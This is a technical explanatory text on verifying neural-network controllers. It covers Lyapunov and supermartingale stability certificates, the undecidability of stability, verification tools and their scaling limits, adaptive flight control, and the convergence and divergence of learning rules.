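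Contraction keeps the effects of a small weight update from building up without limit in a network with memory. If the update changes each step's result by at most 0.01, and contraction halves the gap between the original and updated networks' states at every step, the total effect never exceeds 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + …, or 0.02.

It also means that checking a few steps can prove a claim about all time. After ten steps of the single unit, the starting state affects h by less than 0.001. A verifier can therefore unroll the network for up to ten steps from h = 0 and check every input sequence. If h stays at least 0.001 below a limit in every one of these runs, it stays below that limit forever. With a shrinking factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the verifier would need 44 steps even for a looser margin of 0.01, more than twice the roughly 20 steps that exact methods have handled.

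A contracting network cannot have reliable long-term memory. Two runs that differ only in their first input become ever more alike. With a factor of 0.9, less than 1% of the difference remains after 44 steps, so the network cannot reliably store for an unlimited time whether someone once pressed a button. The unit with weight 2 can store one bit indefinitely because it rests near 0.96 or −0.96, but having two resting points prevents it from being a contraction. A contracting network also cannot run the Turing machine construction, which has to magnify small differences.

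How much this matters depends on the task. John Miller and Moritz Hardt proved in 2018 that feedforward networks can closely approximate contracting recurrent networks. They also found that contracting networks often performed as well as unrestricted ones on standard sequence tasks, perhaps because those tasks needed little long-term memory.

### Stability is undecidable too

Lyapunov functions avoid a search through states, but they don't avoid undecidability. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, proved this in 2001 for systems of the form

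x(t+1) = sat(A x(t))

where sat replaces numbers above 1 with 1 and numbers below −1 with −1. This is a recurrent network with no inputs or biases. No algorithm can determine for every matrix A whether all runs approach zero.

Clipping causes the difficulty. Suppose two units have new values sat(2u − v) and sat(3.5u − 2v). Close to zero, nothing is clipped, and every two steps exactly halve the state. For example, (0.1, 0.1) goes to (0.1, 0.15) and then to (0.05, 0.05). But from (1, 1), the values before clipping are (1, 1.5), which sat clips to (1, 1), so the network stays there. Stability close to zero is easy to check from A alone, but stability from every starting state is undecidable in general.

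The proof again puts a Turing machine inside the network. Stability concerns every starting state, including states that encode configurations the machine could never reach in a normal run. Blondel and colleagues therefore use Philip Hooper's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every possible configuration, rather than the usual halting problem. Stability remains undecidable even when, without clipping, the matrix A would bring every state to exactly zero within a fixed number of steps. It is decidable if A is symmetric.

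Stability is easier to confirm than instability. After one step, every number lies between −1 and 1, and a program can calculate the set of states that remain possible after each further step. If the network is stable, that set eventually lies strictly inside the limits, after which nothing is clipped and the simple check on A completes the proof. If the network is unstable, the program may run for ever. Looking for a repeating loop does not always help, because some unstable networks have no loop except the one that stays at zero.

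Korda extended the result to a linear plant controlled by a ReLU network, since two ReLUs can reproduce sat just as they reproduce the clip function. So nobody can calculate in advance how complicated a certificate a computer has to try. If someone could calculate such a limit, a program could decide stability by trying every certificate up to it. The method is sound but incomplete, so a search that finds no Lyapunov function proves nothing about the system.

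The same problem arises with fairly ordinary controllers. Model predictive control, which is common in industry, chooses each action by solving a small optimisation problem about the predicted future. Löfberg (2026) proves in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* that stability is undecidable even if the controller predicts only one step ahead. In another version of the proof, the plant has only three state variables and six inputs.

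### Polynomial systems

Vladimir Arnold asked in 1976 whether an algorithm could decide stability for polynomial differential equations, and later conjectured that none could. In *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Korda (2026) proved the conjecture for the weaker kind of stability, in which trajectories that start near zero only have to stay near it. The result holds with as few as five variables. Korda obtained it with AI systems, and a Lean proof confirms the main theorem.

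Korda's construction runs a program for at most one step, then restarts it with a limit of two, then three, and so on. Each restart pushes the state farther from zero. If the program halts, the restarts stop, and the state stays within a fixed multiple of its starting distance from zero. Otherwise, there is no such bound. Stability therefore depends on whether the program halts.

A month later, Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) proved in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that the stronger kind of stability, in which trajectories also have to approach zero, is undecidable. Their systems are homogeneous, meaning that every term has the same degree. The result holds for every odd degree of three or more, given enough variables. They also formalised this theorem in Lean.

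Every globally asymptotically stable system of this kind has some Lyapunov function, as mathematicians proved in the mid-twentieth century. But it may not have one of a convenient form. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo found a simple example in 2011:

x' = −x + xy, y' = −y

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that the system is stable, but no polynomial can. A run from x = 1, y = 10 reaches x = 810 by the time y has fallen to 1. If y starts at 20 instead, x reaches 8.9 million by that point. A polynomial V would have to be larger at the start of each run than at these later points, so it would have to grow exponentially with the starting value of y, which no polynomial does. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) shows that a ratio of two polynomials fails as well.

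Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that every stable homogeneous system has a polynomial Lyapunov function. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives a counterexample with only two variables and degree three. Shevchenko and colleagues note that every stable homogeneous system does have a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials. A program that tries ratios of increasing degree will therefore eventually prove any such system stable, but no formula can determine when it should stop searching.

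### Stable but unsafe

The system in which x reaches 810 is globally asymptotically stable, but it would be dangerous if x were a temperature that had to stay below 500. Stability allows any finite excursion on the way to the target. The Lyapunov function limits x, because the state cannot move outside its initial level set, but for the run from x = 1, y = 10 that limit is about 7 × 10^21. A useful safety proof needs a V whose level sets follow the boundary of the safe region, and a V that proves convergence may not help with this.

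A learning network can also converge to an unsafe function, as the recurrent unit did when its weight stopped at 0.9. Yerramalla therefore calls stability a heuristic measure of correctness. Without persistent excitation, even a controller that tracks perfectly may have learned parameters that work only for the commands it has received so far.

The proof also does not cover the choice of target. In the adaptive example, V shows that the plant follows the reference model, so if a command takes the model into a bad state, the plant will follow it there.

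## How are Lyapunov conditions checked by computer, and for what size of system?

A computer checks a Lyapunov function V by looking for a state where V fails to decrease, or by proving that a region contains no such state. The largest system in the recent results below has eight state variables and a controller with 32 hidden units.

A Lyapunov check covers only one step, however long the system runs. For a system that moves in steps, the tool has to show that V is lower after one step from every state in the region except the target. Errors can't build up over later steps, but the check has to cover a whole region of states, including many that no run would visit. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, instead follow a controller and its plant through a fixed number of steps, and they call scalability the central obstacle.

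### Finding V by trial and error

Many tools look for V using a loop called counterexample-guided synthesis. The tool proposes a V, searches for a state where V violates the Lyapunov conditions, uses that state to correct V, and tries again.

For example, in the two-number network under setting A, the new u is 2v and the new v is 0. If V has the form u² + bv² and the first guess is b = 1, the state (0, 1) is a counterexample, because the next state is (2, 0) and V rises from 1 to 4. V falls there only if b is more than 4. A second guess of b = 5 gives the Lyapunov function already found for this setting, so the loop ends.

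V can also be a neural network, known as a neural Lyapunov function. Training then penalises every sampled state where V fails to decrease and adds each counterexample to the training data. The controller is often trained at the same time. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) reports that this joint training often fails from a random start. Its method first trains the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then trains V to fit that controller, and then trains both together. Some of the paper's network designs make V positive everywhere except at the target, so only the decrease has to be checked.

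In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) apply the loop to the system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, which is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. Their V is a ReLU network. One candidate with eight hidden units divides the square −10 ≤ x, y ≤ 10 into 16 regions and is linear on each. Ten of the regions contain violations, which provide new training data. A polynomial could also work on this square, since Matthew Peet proved in 2009 that exponentially stable systems have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions.

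### What a result proves

Even if V decreases everywhere in a box, some runs that start in the box may not reach the target, because a run can leave the box while V is still decreasing. The check does not cover states outside the box. In the system above, the run from x = 1, y = 10 leaves the square on its way to x = 810.

The proof applies to a level set of V, the states inside the box where V is below a number c. This number must be smaller than every value that V could have just after a run leaves the box. A run that starts in the level set can never leave the box, because V would have to rise first, so it approaches the target. The level set is therefore a certified part of the region of attraction, which consists of all states from which the system approaches the target.

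*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a May 2026 tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues, includes the level set in the condition to be checked. For every state in the box, the tool has to prove either that V is at least c, or that V decreases and the next state is still in the box. States outside the level set meet the first condition, so they can't make the check fail.

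The tool reports "verified", "falsified" or, if it runs out of time, "unknown". A counterexample shows that this V is wrong, but the system may still be stable. If the loop never succeeds, the system may be unstable, the network may be too small to represent a suitable V, training may be stuck, or the checker's bounds may be too loose.

### Four kinds of checker

Quantifier elimination is an exact method for statements about polynomials, based on Tarski's theorem. Given the statement "for all u and v other than zero, V decreases", it removes u and v and leaves a condition on b alone, here b > 4. It finds every suitable b without a loop, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

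Sum-of-squares programming tries to write the decrease in V as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. For example, 2u² − 2uv + v² equals (u − v)² + u². Semidefinite programming, a standard kind of optimisation, can search for V and the squares together. According to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), a successful search also gives an estimate of the region of attraction that lies inside the true one. The method is incomplete because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares.

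This method can represent ReLU networks exactly, because y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. For smooth activation functions, *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) provides two substitutes that polynomials can describe.

The solver dReal accepts sines, exponentials and tanh directly, but works with a tolerance. If it reports that no counterexample exists, the conditions are proved. Otherwise, it reports that a counterexample exists when the conditions are allowed to be off by a small amount, which can be a false alarm. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal certified a controller that holds a levitated iron ball at a chosen height, a system with three state variables.

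The fourth method is bound propagation with branch and bound, used by α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition. The tool treats the plant, the controller and V as a single calculation and bounds the change in V over a box of states. It first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient. If it finds none and the bounds are too loose for a proof, it splits the box and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

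Developers can also use these bounds in training, because the bounds vary smoothly enough with the weights for gradient descent. This method, called certified training, improves the proven bound itself instead of only correcting V at individual counterexamples. Li and colleagues report that for a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, it produced a model that was five times faster to verify.

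Yarbrough and colleagues divide the state space into regions along the boundaries where the ReLUs in the Lyapunov function V switch on or off. V is linear on each region, so checking the corners is enough to prove that it is positive. Its decrease is hard to bound only because of the plant's equations. The researchers' method lists these regions over 150 times as fast as competing tools. But they prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

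### Trouble at the target

V stops decreasing at the target, so near the target a checker has to distinguish a tiny decrease from none. For the single unit h(t+1) = tanh(0.5 h(t)) with V = h², the decrease at h = 0.001 is about 0.00000075. A solver with a tolerance of one millionth can't distinguish this from zero.

Splitting into boxes doesn't solve the problem. Between h = 0.5 and h = 1, V is at least 0.25 and its next value is at most about 0.21, so V falls throughout that interval. The same argument works from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.125 to 0.25, and so on. Ten such intervals reach down to about h = 0.001, but no finite number reaches 0.

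The usual solution is to leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do this and note that it can provide practical stability, where the state ends up near the target, but doesn't prove that the state converges to the target. For systems that change continuously, Li and colleagues check only the ring between two level sets. If the conditions hold there, every run that starts inside the outer level set enters the inner one in finite time and stays there.

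A separate proof can cover the part left out. Close to the target, a smooth system behaves almost like a linear one, and linear algebra can provide a quadratic V and a radius within which it works. If the inner level set lies within the region of attraction certified by this local proof, the two proofs together establish full convergence.

The shape of V also matters. A ReLU network can represent V = |h| exactly, as ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h). At h = 0.001, this V falls by 0.0005, hundreds of times as much as V = h² would.

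### The flight controller revisited

An early attempt to check Lyapunov conditions for a learning network by computer dates from 2010, when Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, analysed the type of controller behind NASA's F-15 system. For each of the roll, pitch and yaw rates, let e be the error and i its integral over time. Then

e' = −Kp e − Ki i + d, i' = e

where Kp and Ki are fixed gains and d is the network's correction minus the effect of the damage. If the network cancels the damage perfectly, d is zero.

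Tiwari chose a template with unknown constants for each part of the proof. The assumption was d² ≤ a, the guarantee was e² ≤ c, and the Lyapunov function was V = e² + bi². QEPCAD, a quantifier elimination program, returned a = 1, b = 10 and c = 1. So if d stays between −1 and 1, the error e keeps returning to that same range, whatever the damage or the weights. The proof doesn't limit how large the error can get between returns.

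The reported b doesn't match the printed gains. The rate of change of V is

V' = −2Kp e² + 2(b − Ki)ei + 2ed

Since i can be arbitrarily large, the middle term must be zero, so b must equal Ki. The printed gains give Ki = 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw. The guarantee still holds if b takes these values.

More seriously, the proof assumes the network learns well enough to keep d small. Another of Tiwari's analyses includes the learning rule but treats the damage and the network's basis functions as constant. The basis functions are the quantities that the weights multiply, and they normally depend on the aircraft's motion. With the damage and basis functions held constant, the system is linear, and QEPCAD proved it stable. Tiwari calls the assumption about the basis functions a strong one.

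Tiwari's slides, *Formally Analyzing Adaptive Flight Control*, go further by including the weights in V. The resulting set limits the tracking error and the weights together, even if the basis functions vary within a bound. But the analysis assumes that some ideal weights cancel the damage exactly, and its proof that the state can't leave the set holds only while the error is above a threshold.

The work also revealed a problem with recursive least squares, which some adaptive controllers use to estimate the damaged aircraft's parameters. The estimate never improves if the data vary in the wrong directions, and the model of one controller produced almost exactly such data. In a test with 0.1% random variation added, the estimate was still 10% off after 10,000 updates.

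Tiwari reports that automated tools sometimes could not handle even five-variable models, and the slides describe QEPCAD as "slow and unreliable, but complete". Treating roll, pitch and yaw separately kept each problem small.

### Results for two to eight state variables

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, provide the clearest evidence on scaling. They limit how steeply their networks can vary, which lets them calculate tighter bounds for branch and bound. Each proof also allows for a bounded disturbance, such as wind or friction. The times are for checking the decrease in V, which was the slowest part:

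| System | State variables | Wei and colleagues, on a GPU | dReal | Certified share of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | about 989 s in two trials, over 1 h in two | 72% |
| Mathematical test system | 3 | 1.3 s | about 107 s in one trial, over 1 h in three | 40% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 13 s | over 4 h | 5% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 506 s | over 6 h | – |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | over 12 h | – |

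For the quadrotor and the arm, V had 128 hidden units and the controller had 32. The certified share for the cart and pole is small, but it is 28 times that of a standard linear controller. The proof for the arm excludes a ball of radius 0.24 around the target. This is a large part of a region in which the first joint's angle can differ from its target by at most 0.59.

In the same tests, α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds for the pendulum but returned undefined values or an error for the larger systems. These were software failures in a comparison run by the developers of a rival method, so they don't show how far α,β-CROWN can scale. Its developers contributed a quadrotor problem to the 2026 competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, this problem replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the approximation. To extend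 it to the real equations, someone would have to bound the approximation error and treat it as a disturbance, as Wei and colleagues suggest for inaccurate models.

### Why each extra variable costs so much

A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10^4 cells in two dimensions, 10^12 in six and 10^16 in eight. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would finish the six-dimensional grid in 17 minutes, but would take 116 days for eight dimensions and 32 million years for twelve.

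Adaptive splitting avoids much of this work by using small cells only where V decreases by a small amount. In the single-unit example, ten intervals of different sizes replaced about a thousand equal ones.

Better bounds also reduce the number of cells needed. If a checker uses only a limit on how steeply a function can vary, its error is proportional to the cell's width. Adding the slope at the cell's centre and a limit on the curvature makes the error proportional to the square of the width. Cells can then be a tenth of the region's width instead of a hundredth for roughly the same accuracy, which shrinks the six-dimensional grid from 10^12 cells to 10^6. Wei and colleagues prove that for smooth functions, this halves the exponent in the worst-case number of cells. The exponent still grows with the number of state variables.

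Their check took 19 times as long for four variables as for two, 38 times as long for six as for four, and 68 times as long for eight as for six. These are different systems, so the trend is only rough. If each further pair of variables also multiplied the time by 68, ten variables would take about a month and twelve about five years. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) also names high-dimensional systems as a remaining challenge, both for producing training data and for verification.

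Some large systems consist of many small ones, such as vehicles driving in a line. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives each small system its own controller and Lyapunov function, which avoids searching all their states together. This method doesn't help with a single network whose hidden units all affect one another.

### Memory and changing weights

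When a controller has memory, its hidden units are also state variables. For a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, splitting each axis once would give 2^128 boxes, or about 3 × 10^38. Checking whether the matrix W shortens every vector is still easy at that size, but many useful networks fail this test.

Detailleur and colleagues extend sum-of-squares verification to recurrent networks, which can act as controllers with memory. The method doesn't split the state space, but its calculations also grow with the number of variables. Proving that a general fourth-degree polynomial in 128 variables is a sum of squares means matching about 12 million coefficients, far more than standard solvers can handle.

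*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a quadrotor controller that doesn't receive the full state. A second small network, called an observer, estimates the state from sensor readings and carries the estimate forward as a memory. The questions covered random parts of the region and had a limit of 200 seconds each.

None of these results from 2025 and 2026 covers weights that change during use. The aircraft controller with 1,000 adjustable weights has a state of 1,010 numbers, far more than the eight in the largest system Wei and colleagues tested. Their method could still cover a learning component whose output is bounded, because its proofs allow for bounded disturbances, but it could not show that learning improves the controller.

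## What do stochastic convergence results prove about a learning network?

Stochastic convergence results prove that a learning rule's weights settle at a target with probability 1, under conditions on the data and on the size of the learning steps. Related certificates prove an upper limit on the chance that a random system ever enters a bad state. Like Lyapunov functions, both work without listing the system's states.

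An ordinary Lyapunov proof does not work with noisy data, because the next sample can push a weight away from its correct value and so raise the Lyapunov function.

Even the claim that the weight always converges is too strong. A fair coin could land heads forever, and a program estimating the chance of heads from those tosses would settle on 100%. But the probability of n heads in a row is 1/2^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so an endless sequence of heads has probability 0. A weight converges almost surely if the runs in which it converges have a total probability of 1, which leaves any exceptions with a total probability of 0.

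### One weight learning from noisy samples

Suppose a network with a single weight w predicts wx and has to learn y = 2x. In every sample, x is 1 or −1, and y is 2x plus noise of +1 or −1, all decided by fair coin tosses. The learning rule is

w(t+1) = w(t) + a(t) × (y − w(t)x) × x

where a(t) is the step size. Since x² = 1, each update moves w a fraction a(t) of the way towards yx, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3.

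With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, w is the average of the values of yx so far. By the law of large numbers, w converges to 2 almost surely. After 10,000 samples, the typical error is 0.01.

With a constant step a, the weight approaches 2 and then fluctuates around it indefinitely, with a standard deviation of √(a/(2 − a)), which is 0.23 for a step of 0.1 and 0.07 for a step of 0.01. The smaller step reduces the fluctuation, but it takes 459 samples instead of 44 to remove 99% of the initial error.

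The band describes typical errors, not the largest one. With a step of 0.1, a run of 29 samples with yx = 3 leaves w above 2.9 if it started anywhere between 1 and 3. Such a run is very rare, but it happens with probability 1 over unlimited time.

### The Robbins–Monro conditions

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro founded the study of such rules, called stochastic approximation, in 1951. Their conditions on the step sizes are

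a(1) + a(2) + a(3) + … = ∞

a(1)² + a(2)² + a(3)² + … < ∞

The steps must have an infinite sum so that the weight can reach the target from any distance. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum. They multiply the initial error by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and the product of these factors is 1/2. A weight that starts at 0 with a target of 2 therefore gets only to 1 on average, however many samples are used.

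The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum so that the variance of the noise still to come after step t shrinks to zero as t grows. When the errors are independent, the variance of their total is the sum of their variances, each proportional to the square of a step size. A constant step size fails this condition because every sample adds as much noise as the last. Step sizes of 1/t meet both conditions.

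The condition on the squares is sufficient but not always necessary. In this example, steps of 1/√t also work, although the sum of their squares is infinite. Zhang (2025) notes in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* that handling steps that shrink this slowly requires more recent theory.

### A Lyapunov argument for random steps

The natural choice of V for this learner is the squared error, (w − 2)². Given the current weight, the expected value of V after the next step is

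(1 − a)² V + a²

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. V is not a supermartingale, because when w is 2, V is 0 and its next value is a². But it is close to one, because its possible increases have a finite sum.

Robbins and David Siegmund proved a theorem for such cases in 1971. In the special case that Zhang uses, V is never negative, the steps meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, and for some constant C

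expected next V ≤ (1 − a)V + Ca²

V then approaches zero almost surely. The one-weight learner satisfies the inequality with C = 1, so w converges to 2.

The proof resembles the one for ordinary Lyapunov functions. Let R be the sum of the squares of all the remaining step sizes, and add it to V. R is finite and shrinks to zero. A step of size a may raise the expected value of V by up to a², but it lowers R by a², so V + R is a supermartingale. Its expected value falls by at least aV per step and can't go below zero, so the sum of aV is finite almost surely. Joseph Doob proved that a non-negative supermartingale almost surely approaches a limit, and since R shrinks to zero, V approaches the same limit. That limit must be zero, because the step sizes have an infinite sum and a positive limit would make the sum of aV infinite.

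Another method follows the weight's average motion. On average, the rule moves w in the direction 2 − w, which corresponds to the differential equation w' = 2 − w. Each step counts as a(t) units of time. As the steps shrink, more samples fit into one unit of this time, so their noise averages out and the weight follows a solution of the equation more closely. The equation isn't random, so an ordinary Lyapunov function can prove that its solutions approach 2. The method also needs a proof that the weight stays bounded, which can be the harder part.

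Elapsed time grows very slowly when the steps shrink as 1/t. The first million samples add up to about 14 units of it, and the next unit takes another 1.7 million samples.

### Limiting the risk along the way

Like ordinary stability, almost-sure convergence doesn't rule out unsafe values along the way. If the weight starts at 2 and the first step size is 1, the first sample moves it to 1 or 3. If any value below 1.5 is unsafe, half of all runs become unsafe after one sample, even though the weight converges to 2 almost surely.

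An inequality Jean Ville proved in 1939 can bound this risk. If V is a non-negative supermartingale, the chance that it ever reaches a level c is at most V(start)/c. If V starts at 1 and is at least 20 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever entering one is at most 5%. The same bound applies to someone who starts with £1 and plays only fair games without borrowing. If the chance of ever reaching £20 were above 5%, the player could stop at £20 and have more than £1 on average, which fair games don't allow.

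The inequality also applies to the learner, with V + R as the supermartingale. Suppose training has brought w to 2, and learning continues with steps of 1/101, 1/102 and so on. V starts at 0 and R at just under 0.01. For w to move 0.5 away from 2, V would have to reach 0.25. The chance that this ever happens is at most 0.01/0.25, or 4%. This guarantee holds for unlimited time, even if the weight never stops changing, but it depends on a good starting point, small steps, a known noise level and a fixed target.

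### Certificates for controllers in a noisy world

Most recent work on supermartingale certificates concerns controllers with fixed weights. The randomness comes from the environment, such as gusts of wind.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A robot starts at distance 10 from its target. Each step moves it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and 0.01 farther away with probability 1/4. The distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, so the robot reaches the target with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is at most 10/0.005, or 2,000.

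The distance is a poor choice of V for safety because it shows only that the chance of ever slipping back to 10.03 is at most 10/10.03, or 99.7%. A better V starts at 1, triples with every slip and falls to a third of its value with every step forward. Its expected next value equals its present value, because 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 3 = 1, so it is also a supermartingale. The robot can get to 10.03 only if this V reaches 27, so the chance is at most 1/27, or 3.7%.

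In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as V. Their V is a ranking supermartingale, a function whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target region. Computer scientists had introduced these functions to prove that randomized programs eventually stop. V doesn't have to be zero at the target, which makes it easier to train. It also puts an upper bound on the expected time to reach the target, as in the robot example.

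The checking loop is much like the one for Lyapunov functions, but the checker has to bound an average over all possible disturbances. Lechner and colleagues divide the disturbances into small cells, take an upper bound on V in each, and weight it by the cell's probability, because random sampling would give only an estimate. They proved that two controllers almost surely bring their systems into a region around the target. The proof needs a region that no disturbance can push the system out of, rather than a single point, because the noise keeps moving the system.

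*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) adds a safety guarantee. It requires V to be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state, and to fall by a fixed amount on average until the system reaches the target. The system then reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least p. The proof relies on the ratio between these two bounds because random disturbances may push the system out of any level set of V. The certified probabilities were 93.3% for a simple two-variable system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task.

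They also tried to certify three controllers that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training. The method certified none of them when it left the controllers unchanged, but it certified two, at 96.7% and 80.9%, when it could retrain the controller together with V.

Certifying a high probability requires a steep V: for 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. The checker relies on a limit on V's steepness to cover each cell of a grid, so a steep V needs tiny cells. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) trained a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also calculated tighter limits on steepness. With both changes, they certified 99.9999% on four two-variable tasks, averaging under three minutes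 per task.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extended neural certificates to systems that change continuously, including a noisy pendulum. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, then certified larger systems of this kind by training V directly on proven bounds instead of on sampled states:

| Work | System | State variables | Result |
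|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | Linear system, pendulum | 2 | reaches the target region almost surely |
| Žikelić and colleagues | Linear system, pendulum, collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4–93.3% |
| Badings and colleagues | Four control tasks | 2 | 99.9999% |
| Kong and colleagues | Model of the XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 95% |
| Kong and colleagues | Mathematical test system | 5 | 95% |
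| Kong and colleagues | Mathematical test system | 10 | 99.99%, if V is also valid in a small unchecked region |

The proof for the five-variable system took about 32 hours and used 342,000 cells, while the proof for the three-variable version took 11 minutes. Training the aircraft's controller and certificate together took about 23 hours.

The ten-variable result took less than ten seconds because it relies on random samples instead of cells. After testing 100,000 random states, Kong and colleagues could be almost certain that V's conditions fail in at most 0.13% of the state space. In ten dimensions, however, a cube with 0.13% of the volume is more than half as wide as the whole region in every direction. If V's conditions fail somewhere that runs pass through, the 99.99% figure no longer holds.

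A search for V can succeed in principle, at least for some systems. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, every system that meets such a requirement has a certificate of a related form. It leaves methods for finding certificates in higher dimensions to future work.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, might provide a suitable V as a by-product. It often estimates a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the target region, and always reaches that region and stays there. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that the highest possible value minus the actual value is then a supermartingale.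 They prove similar results for any property in temporal logic, given suitable rewards and a limit on expected waiting times. They tested the idea only on small grid worlds, where a computer can calculate the value function exactly. For a larger system, reinforcement learning would give only an estimate, which would still need checking.

### When the data change

Shrinking steps make a learner converge by gradually reducing how much it learns from each new sample. Suppose the one-weight learner has averaged 10,000 samples and the correct weight then changes from 2 to 1. After another 10,000 samples, w is still about 1.5. The average error takes 990,000 samples after the change to fall to 0.01. A learner with a constant step of 0.1 needs 44, although its weight then keeps fluctuating by about 0.23.

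The convergence theorem assumes a fixed target, so it doesn't cover the sudden damage that the F-15's network was meant to handle. A controller that followed the theorem's step sizes would be slowest to adapt after a long uneventful flight.

Engineers often keep the step constant and accept that w will stay in a band around the correct weight instead of converging to it. If the correct weight drifts by 0.001 per sample, a step of 0.1 leaves w about 0.01 behind on average, while a step of 0.01 leaves it 0.1 behind but with much less noise. The best step depends on how fast the correct weight drifts, which may not be known in advance, so the proof has to assume a limit on the drift.

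A certificate for a fixed controller has the same weakness, because its proof assumes a particular environment. Giacobbe and colleagues monitor whether a certificate remains valid in use. Their monitor tracks the fortune of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the certificate at every step, winning when V falls by less than the certificate requires. As long as the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can increase the fortune on average, so the fortune is itself a non-negative supermartingale. If the monitor raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 20, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

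The monitor can miss real failures. In one test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller's response by 5%, which made the certificate invalid at every step. Three versions of the monitor raised the alarm in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. When the response was weakened by 20%, all three caught every failure, but typically only after 1,300 to 2,300 observations, which might be too late to save an aircraft.

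### Convergence to a bad network

For the one-weight learner, the average squared error has a single lowest point, at w = 2, but the error of a multi-layer network can have many low points and flat regions. The standard theorems for such networks prove only that the slope of the average error approaches zero. Training slows down where the slope is zero, whether or not the network performs well there.

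A very small network can have this problem. Suppose it computes ReLU(wx), all inputs are positive, and it should learn y = 2x. If w starts at −1, the output is 0 for every input. Small changes to w don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and training never changes w. The weight has converged even though the network's output is wrong for every input.

Starting from random weights helps in some cases. Jason Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that, for smooth error functions and small enough steps, gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids a common type of stationary point that is not a minimum. It can still get stuck in bad minima or in flat regions like the one in this example, where every negative starting weight fails. In larger networks, other units can often compensate for a dead one, and in practice training frequently reaches a low error. A developer can also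 freeze the finished network and verify it directly, without a convergence theorem.

### Reinforcement learning can diverge

Some learning rules don't converge, even with suitable step sizes. Temporal-difference learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, estimates the value of each state. After every move, it adjusts the old state's estimate towards the reward plus a discounted estimate for the new state.

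Suppose there are two states whose estimated values are w and 2w, the discount is 0.9 and every reward is 0. The correct weight is then 0. A move from the first state to the second changes the weight to

w + a(0.9 × 2w − w) = (1 + 0.8a)w

With a step of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update, so a hundred updates multiply it by about 2,200. Raising the estimate for the first state raises the estimate for the second by twice as much, so the learner's target rises faster than the estimate being updated. Steps of 1/t don't stop the growth, because a million updates still multiply w by about 68,000.

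What happens next in the second state could prevent this. If the system stays there, each further update changes w to

w + a(0.9 × 2w − 2w) × 2 = (1 − 0.4a)w

which is a fall of 4% for the same step. Two of these updates are enough to cancel one of the others. A policy that stays in the second state produces plenty of them. But in off-policy learning, the data come from a different policy from the one the learner is evaluating. If that other policy returns to the first state after every move, the data never show what happens when the system stays, and w grows without limit.

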